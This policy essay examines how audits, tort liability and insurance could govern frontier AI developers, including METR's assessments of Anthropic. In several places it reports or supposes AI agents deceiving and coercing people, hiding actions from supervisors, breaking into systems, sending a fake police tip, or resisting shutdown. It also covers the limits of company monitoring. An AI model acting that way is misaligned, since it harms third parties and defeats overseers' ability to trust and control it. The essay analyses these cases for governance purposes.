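Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers instead of measuring them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

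The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Re-checks are the hardest of the three to copy in AI. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, and a second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access. But nobody can re-check an open-ended search by repeating it, because two competent people may look in different places. A lazy or compliant auditor is therefore hardest to catch in open-ended searches, which are the part of auditing most relevant to unforeseen harm.

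Random assignment and central payment would transfer more easily. Brundage and colleagues do not require either, but they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people moving between companies and auditors. The Illinois ban on financial interests would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, which was that auditors hoped to be hired again.

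METR avoided the problem of fees by refusing payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

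METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. Social ties could still affect which questions an assessor thinks to ask, and outsiders couldn't tell from the report. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared its resident assessors to bank examiners, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can send them away.

### What METR found at Anthropic

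Two pieces of work from the autumn of 2026 show what an assessor can achieve on these terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

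A certificate reading "risk: low" would have left out most of this. If models are safe because they are weak, that assurance stops being valid as they improve, and the reader needs to know that.

The second piece of work took far more effort. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

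The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. What remains is largely an analysis of benchmark scores, which gives a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR suggests two explanations for the gap but can't settle the matter in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may well be true, but readers can't check it. When evidence is redacted in this way, the public must rely on the assessor's word instead of the company's, so the assessor's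 independence matters more.

The redactions did less damage because METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and internal reporting. The company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was arguably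 accurate, but nobody could have seen what was wrong with it without the private report.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for research acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's work prompted this.

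### The terms of entry

When access is voluntary, the company helps set the terms. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms on October 15. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff, with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

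OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR again, and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. An agreed scope is reasonable for testing a particular claim, but it is a handicap in Case C because both sides have to decide where the assessor may look before anyone knows where the problem is.

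Embedded assessors also need employees who will talk to them frankly. On October 9 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

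The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that lets assessors in must be able to limit what employees tell them, but employees who have to guess the limits will probably say less than the assessor needs to hear. Access agreements would reduce both problems if they specified what staff may tell an assessor and protected those who comply. Otherwise, employees may not volunteer observations that fit no category, which are the kind most likely to matter in Case C.

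### Too few auditors

Demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. The White House's task force on superintelligence, SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Companies that signed the White House's earlier accord on superintelligence, including Anthropic, had already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Two of the three main federal bills would rely on independent verification organisations, and the third would put government evaluators inside the companies. A new California bill would place third-party auditors inside AI companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

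A developer can sign a contract by the end of December, but it is less clear who will do the work. METR took eleven weeks to answer essentially one question about one company, and it is now on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists. Large consultancies could supply people quickly, but they will find it easier to recruit staff who can compare documents with a checklist than staff who can notice a model behaving strangely. A rushed deadline could therefore produce many compliance checks but very little searching for strange behavior.

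Brundage and colleagues recognise the shortage and recommend an accreditation scheme and joint teams that combine expertise from several organisations. They also propose waiting periods for people who change sides, which would protect independence but shrink the pool of experts. That pool is already so small that such moves are common. Of the people who worked on Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study of California's law, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

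If a shortage of skilled assessors means that the same few organisations assess every major developer, they are likely to overlook the same problems at each one. Their skill may justify this risk when the dangers are known, but there is a good argument for having several groups with different training look for unknown dangers at the same company, even if some of them are less expert.

### Leaks and false comfort

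Companies reasonably worry about letting outsiders see how they build and protect their models. A thief who can't get into OpenAI might try its assessors, which have smaller security budgets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models earlier in the year, and had later probed its systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues propose letting selected members of an audit team see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work under similar restrictions. These methods should prevent most leaks, but a summary is a poor substitute for the material itself when the auditor is looking for something the summary's designer had not thought of.

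Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse for redactions. They may be less worried about competitors than about embarrassment or a critical audit report being used as evidence in court. Letting the assessor disclose that a redaction took place, as METR could, is a simple safeguard. Giving a regulator the right to read the full text would be a better one.

The more serious objection is that audits can leave people worse informed. An official in Gujarat who believed the old reports would have thought that nearly every plant was obeying the law. Even honest audits of frontier developers could mislead the public if people take a finding that a company followed its framework to mean that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger of box-ticking. They propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron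 scandal. They also want auditors to state the level of assurance and the assumptions behind each conclusion. A conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

Those measures would make findings about known dangers easier to interpret. An auditor who has searched for unknown dangers and found none should report where they looked, for how long, and what they weren't allowed to see, rather than issue a pass.

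## Liability: paying for harm after it happens

People who sue an AI company usually have to show that the company could have predicted the harm. How strictly courts apply this requirement largely determines whether liability can deal with dangers that legislators and auditors have missed. The requirement applies at different points in different kinds of claim.

| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove | Where foreseeability matters |
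|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage that was not too remote | Duty, breach and remoteness |
| Product liability, United States | A product was defective and caused the injury | Often in deciding whether a design or warning was defective; states differ |
| Product liability, EU (new directive) | A product was defective and caused damage | Mainly in the company's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect |
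| Abnormally dangerous activity, United States | The activity is abnormally dangerous, which courts judge by weighing several factors, and it caused the harm | The harm must be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous; some courts also ask whether the risk was foreseeable |
| Escape of dangerous things from land, England | Something dangerous escaped and did damage | The type of damage must have been foreseeable |

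### Negligence

The classic case on duty is Helen Palsgraf's, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway staff were helping a passenger onto a train when a parcel fell. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and in the panic a set of scales fell on Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The staff had been careless with the parcel but could not have known what was in it, and the court held that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty to guard against such an injury. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) reports that most economists who have written about the case approve of the ruling, because making the railway pay would not have led it to prevent the accident.

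Foreseeability also matters when a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, since nobody can weigh the cost of a precaution against a danger they could not have known about. But a company can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors were no more careful. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk, and the court found a breach of duty. They argue that voluntary standards for AI may already influence courts for similar reasons. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks the norms of AI are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, which includes negligence, as Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability*.

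The claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. Suppose a stadium should have a ten-foot fence but the owner builds a nine-foot one. In Ben-Shahar's account, the owner should pay for damage from a ball that clears the fence at nine and a half feet, but not from one that clears it at twelve, because a proper fence would not have stopped it. An AI developer that left out a safeguard could similarly argue that the attacker would have got round it anyway.

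Finally, the damage must not be too remote. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough that a child could foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. The size of the injury doesn't have to be foreseeable either. If a careless driver hits someone with an unusually thin skull, the driver pays for the whole injury. Only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, and lawyers can argue at length about how broadly to define it.

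Under negligence law, a company isn't liable for harm if it took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is therefore an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

### Strict liability and the contaminated borehole

Under strict liability, a developer can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but the risk usually still has to be foreseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing several factors, including how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. The latest edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, uses a more direct test of whether the activity creates a foreseeable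 and highly significant risk even when people take care. Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but probably not if the visitor trips over it while it is asleep. Similarly, if a court found frontier AI abnormally dangerous because of cyberattacks, a developer might not be strictly liable for a quite different kind of harm.

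Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for this category (under its older name, "ultrahazardous") on the grounds that nobody can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, also compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Neither argument depends on unforeseen harm, which is sensible because even strict liability tends to fail in such cases.

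In *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), a water company sued a tannery that for years had spilled small amounts of a solvent used to degrease pelts. The solvent seeped through the floor and travelled 1.3 miles underground to a borehole that supplied drinking water, according to Quimbee's *Cambridge Water Co. v. Eastern Counties Leather PLC*. The water company had to stop using the borehole. One of its claims relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century rule that makes people strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land.

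The House of Lords found for the tannery. The judges held that even under *Rylands* the claimant must prove that the defendant could have foreseen damage of the relevant type. At the time of the main spills, a reasonable manager might have worried that fumes would overcome a worker, but not that spilling a few litres of solvent at a time would make distant drinking water unusable. The water company therefore bore the loss, although it had done nothing wrong and nobody doubted that the solvent had come from the tannery.

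The court could have decided otherwise, since *Rylands* already excused claimants from proving carelessness. But according to the Estates Gazette report of the case, the judges thought it generally more appropriate for Parliament than the courts to impose strict liability on high-risk operations. A cautious judge today could make a similar argument in a case against a frontier AI developer.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

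American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, though this may be changing. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) cites a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a chatbot's failure to intervene when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The claims include negligence and strict product liability, and in May 2025 the judge allowed the product claims to proceed.

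The EU has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both. This substantially helps anyone suing over a model whose workings even its developer doesn't fully understand.

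But the company can use a development-risk defence, which frees it from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant, and so is normal practice in its industry. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, when interpreting the previous directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. An adviser to the court gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find. A rival AI laboratory's unpublished safety results would probably also count as inaccessible, so secrecy between developers could strengthen the defence.

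The defence is narrower for AI than for a toaster in one respect, because the relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Most frontier developers run their models on servers they control and update them regularly, so what they learn after release can count against them. Member states may also remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

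Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for professional purposes. If an AI agent copies a business's database, the business must rely on other law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, but Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

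### Can liability deter what nobody has imagined?

There is a respectable argument that courts are right to excuse unforeseeable harm. Ben-Shahar traces it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Steven Shavell. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of making people pay for harm is to make them behave more safely beforehand.
2. How safely they behave depends on the dangers they believe in, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.
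3. People give no weight to a harm they have not imagined.
4. So the prospect of paying for that harm doesn't change what they do.
5. Lawsuits are expensive, and there is no point in incurring the expense for nothing.

On this view, courts should leave the victim to bear the loss. One could object that liability also exists to compensate victims, such as the water company in Cambridge. But if compensation were its only purpose, a public fund might provide it more cheaply than a lawsuit.

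A better objection is that people can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. In Ben-Shahar's example, someone who might hand a loaded gun to a child can't list everything that could go wrong but knows the list is long, and the threat of liability for all of it is a good reason not to hand over the gun. Shavell himself argued that liability for unforeseen harm can reduce how much of a risky activity people undertake, even if they don't learn from it which precautions to take. A frontier developer could respond by releasing a model to fewer users at first, or by giving it less access to outside systems.

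People can also choose how much to learn about risks, and later work by Shavell and others examined how liability affects their incentive to do so. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has an unidentified serious fault, which would cause $100 million of harm. An open-ended search costs $2 million and would find half of such faults in time to fix them. If the developer has to pay for unforeseen harm, the search saves it an expected $5 million, which is more than the search costs. If the developer isn't liable for unforeseen harm, the search saves it nothing. The search may even increase its liability, because a fault that it finds but doesn't fix properly has become foreseeable.

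Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under negligence law, a company may avoid investigating or documenting risks for fear of creating evidence against itself. They suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate, count investigation as evidence of reasonable care, or impose strict liability for certain risks. Ben-Shahar describes a related proposal to replace unforeseeability with "expensive foreseeability", which would excuse only harms that would have cost too much to anticipate.

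The incentive to search still depends on how likely the company already thinks a hidden fault is. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% would expect the search to save only $50,000, so it wouldn't pay for one. This developer is also likely to release its model sooner. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to a winner's curse, in which the companies that go furthest are those that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational.

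Developers would miss some harms even with the most thorough search they could afford. For those harms, liability could affect only how much developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful work, since developers can't charge for all the benefits they create. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on other people for free.

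The case for excusing unforeseeable harm is therefore convincing for a freak accident on a railway platform, but much weaker for a company that has large research teams and keeps building systems it expects to behave in ways it didn't predict.

### How victims go unpaid

Many valid claims never lead to payment. Slow courts matter less if a legislature settles the rules in advance, because companies respond to what they expect to pay, which is why Weil wants legislation. A harder problem is that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

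When the victim does find out, the developer and the user can blame each other. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist on who pays for damage by rogue agents, and that both the developer and the user shape an agent's behaviour. Suppose a business tells an agent to collect overdue debts and the agent breaks into a customer's account. The business assigned the task, but the agent arrived at the break-in using a model that the developer had trained.

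Even perfect information might not show how to divide liability between parties. Ben-Shahar gives the example of two fires, one with a 10% chance of destroying a field and the other with a 20% chance. Together they have a 50% chance, so 20 percentage points of the risk come from the combination, and economists have found no principled way to allocate them. One proposal is to charge each party for all the harm that would not have happened without that party's actions. The payments could then total more than the damage, and the excess would go to the state. This would preserve both parties' incentives, but it is very different from what courts now do.

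Some harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If an AI system costs ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. Group lawsuits help only when the victims can show a common cause. Damage to elections or public debate may not count as a legal injury. Weil adds the case of a company that publishes a model that foreign rivals learn from. Their progress pressures a third company to hurry, and it releases something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible for the harm caused by the third company's release.

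### Could the developers pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) considers whether a sudden $20 billion liability would leave AI companies judgment-proof. It finds this very implausible for the largest listed companies, such as Google's parent, but plausible for many startups. OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain cases because they might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster had scared those investors away.

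Those estimates used figures from 2025 and earlier, and these companies' finances change quickly. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but its 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, and one report put its losses that year at $5 billion. A high valuation gives victims limited assurance of being paid, because it reflects what investors expect from a healthy business and could collapse after the disaster that produced the claims. If the company went bankrupt, injured people would generally have to share what was left with its other unsecured creditors.

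Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes also depends on the size of the harm. The leading developers could probably pay for $1 billion in property damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but most of them could not pay for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* also doubts that lack of assets is the main problem. It suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Startup managers may fear falling behind their rivals more than a ruinous lawsuit. The paper cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms take less care than their limited assets alone would predict if they mainly fear failing because of low profits, but may take more care than is efficient if they mainly fear being ruined by an accident.

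### Weil's proposal: pay for the near miss

Nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe, so Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. These damages would penalize the company for the risk it took.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

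Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here S is the claimant's punitive award, N is the expected harm too large to compensate, C_P is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected. In the example, N is $2 billion and C_P/C_T is 1%. E_P/E_A adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophic risk. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P over all the compensable harms. A claimant whose E_P is half the average would receive half the award that an average E_P would give.

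Because C_T is an expected value, it depends on how likely the harm was. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, C_T would be $1 million and the formula would produce awards ten times as large. Without that increase, the company would pay $2 billion one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time, which is far less than the risk it imposed. Weil suggests that juries could in practice count the harm the system has actually done, but this easier method would often set the awards too low.

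Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles to punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Anthropic's admission that its models acted recklessly in Case B wouldn't establish that the company was reckless. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation will satisfy constitutional due process, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one.

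In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that such awards may be unconstitutional, that smaller harms related to catastrophe may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates of the risk would be erratic. If one jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the total award would be $2 billion in the first case and $20 million in the second. Companies might then find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

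Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk requires some estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury at least has a specific failure to examine. This is true, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate for the whole industry, while a jury decides only the case in front of it. Variation between juries seems to me a more serious problem than the general difficulty of estimating the risk.

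A catastrophe may also happen without a near miss first. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warning shots are unlikely, and concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might learn to eliminate them without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The adjustment for how closely an injury is related to catastrophe is meant to prevent this, but it is among the hardest numbers to estimate.

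### The administration's reliance on existing law

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration made liability central to its AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

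On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, SI Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay, but didn't specify the consequences. Emergent's later report, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limiting regulatory liability would not by itself stop victims from suing.

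Refusing to shield companies preserves whatever liability they already have but adds none. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and a victim's civil claim faces the problems of duty, causation and foreseeability described above. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible. Even Weil (2026), one of the strongest advocates of liability, calls for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. An administration that wants lawsuits to replace regulation would probably need Congress to pass new liability rules first.

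Stanciuc describes two attempts to write liability rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

### The three cases

In Case A, where a criminal uses a model to steal customer records, the claimant will have difficulty showing that a better safeguard would have stopped the theft, especially if the criminal could have used another model. Foreseeability will probably be less of an obstacle. Courts may also disagree about whether a developer must protect strangers from its customers, as they have about gun manufacturers. The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses this case most directly. In the meantime, victims will find it easier to sue the company that lost their records,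 which gives that company a reason to improve its security but does little to change the developer's behaviour.

Liability fits Case B better. The developer was running its own models, so there was no customer to share the blame, and unauthorised access to computers is a foreseeable kind of harm even if the route was a surprise. The reasoning in *Hughes* would favour the victims. But they might not recover much, because the known damage was small and courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses than injuries or damaged property. They also have to know whom to sue. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Weil's punitive damages would greatly increase the sums if a jury saw the incidents as near misses. Such damages would also have given Anthropic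 a strong reason not to publish what it found.

Case C is much like Cambridge Water. A negligence claim would almost certainly fail, and a claim based on abnormally dangerous activity would succeed only if the court defined the danger broadly. Under the European directive, the result would depend on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A fault that existing tests would have revealed is discoverable even if nobody thought to run them, so some victims of Case C who would lose elsewhere could win in Europe. Weil's formula is of limited help here. He would estimate N partly by testing models for specific routes to catastrophe, and he acknowledges that the total would be only a lower bound because it leaves out routes that nobody evaluated. Broader warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist being shut down, could partly make up for that omission.

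A legislature could go further and make developers pay for any kind of harm their models cause, foreseeable or not. It would have to say so explicitly, because if a statute only removed the need to prove carelessness, as Trahan's draft would, judges might still require that the type of damage be foreseeable, as the House of Lords did with *Rylands*. The legislature would also have to allow enough time for claims. Under the European directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or twenty-five years for injuries that are slow to appear, and some of the cancers caused by early X-ray work took longer than that to appear.

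## Insurance: who carries the loss, and whether insurers reduce it

Insurers pay about 90% of the compensation that injured people receive, according to estimates cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. A well-insured frontier developer would therefore feel the threat of liability mainly through its insurer's yearly premium and conditions. Insurance could make the developer more careful or less careful, but only if an insurer is willing to cover it.

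### How insurers price and limit a risk

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bakeries, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that does $100,000 of damage. It expects about 100 fires a year, costing $10 million in total, so it must charge each bakery $1,000 a year plus something for its staff and reserves. If the fires are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 a year, and a modest reserve is enough.

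Now suppose all the bakeries use the same oven, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that burns every one of them down. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing for decades and then $1 billion at once. It must have $1 billion available every year, and the investors who provide that money want a return on it, so the premium may rise beyond what bakers will pay.

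Insurers can reduce their exposure by leaving others to bear part of the loss. With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss. A limit caps the insurer's payment, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from coverage.

When many businesses rely on the same few AI models, one model's failure could harm them all at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't price the failure of a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses such a failure against six traditional criteria for an insurable risk: losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of one another, limited in size, affordable to insure and not deliberate. The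 failure of a shared model clearly violates three, because the losses are neither independent nor limited, and the premium would be too high. Hurricanes also hit many policyholders together, but insurers can measure wind speed, and they have no comparable scale for a bad model update.

A single developer's liability may also be too large to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* says that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion. For comparison, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

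The lack of past losses to learn from is a less serious obstacle. Trout points out that every new risk has this problem, and that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout worries more about rapid change, because this year's tests may be of little use in predicting how next year's model will behave.

### Can insurers make their customers safer?

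Philadelphia's closely packed wooden houses often burned in the eighteenth century. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how Benjamin Franklin founded a policyholder-owned fire insurer there in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and improved firefighters' equipment. A householder who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street has fewer fires to pay for.

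Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers have much the same tools as a regulator. They can charge careful customers less, inspect and coach customers, refuse to cover anyone who falls below a standard, and deny claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), collect less encouraging examples, in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate with one another, or helped customers avoid liability through token compliance and hiding information.

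AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would judge AI companies more honestly than auditors do, because insurers pay when they are wrong. American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars, and they need the ratings to be accurate. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had no such stake. But an insurer competing for a few very large customers may also be tempted to be lenient, and if the danger is rare, the person who underpriced it may have retired before anyone discovers the mistake.

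Trout's model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* is consistent with both sets of examples. Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes, but competition and overconfidence lead it to spend $60 million. Once insured, it has less to lose and cuts this to $45 million, which is moral hazard. If the insurer's conditions force it to spend another $30 million, spending rises to $75 million and insurance has reduced harm. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire that prompts another $5 million of spending, the total is $50 million, and the public would have been safer without the insurance.

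Insurance can therefore improve safety only where companies are too careless to begin with, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout thinks frontier developers are too careless about catastrophes, for several reasons:

- They are racing for market share.
- Rivals can copy the results of expensive safety research.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of them all, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.
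- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare dangers.

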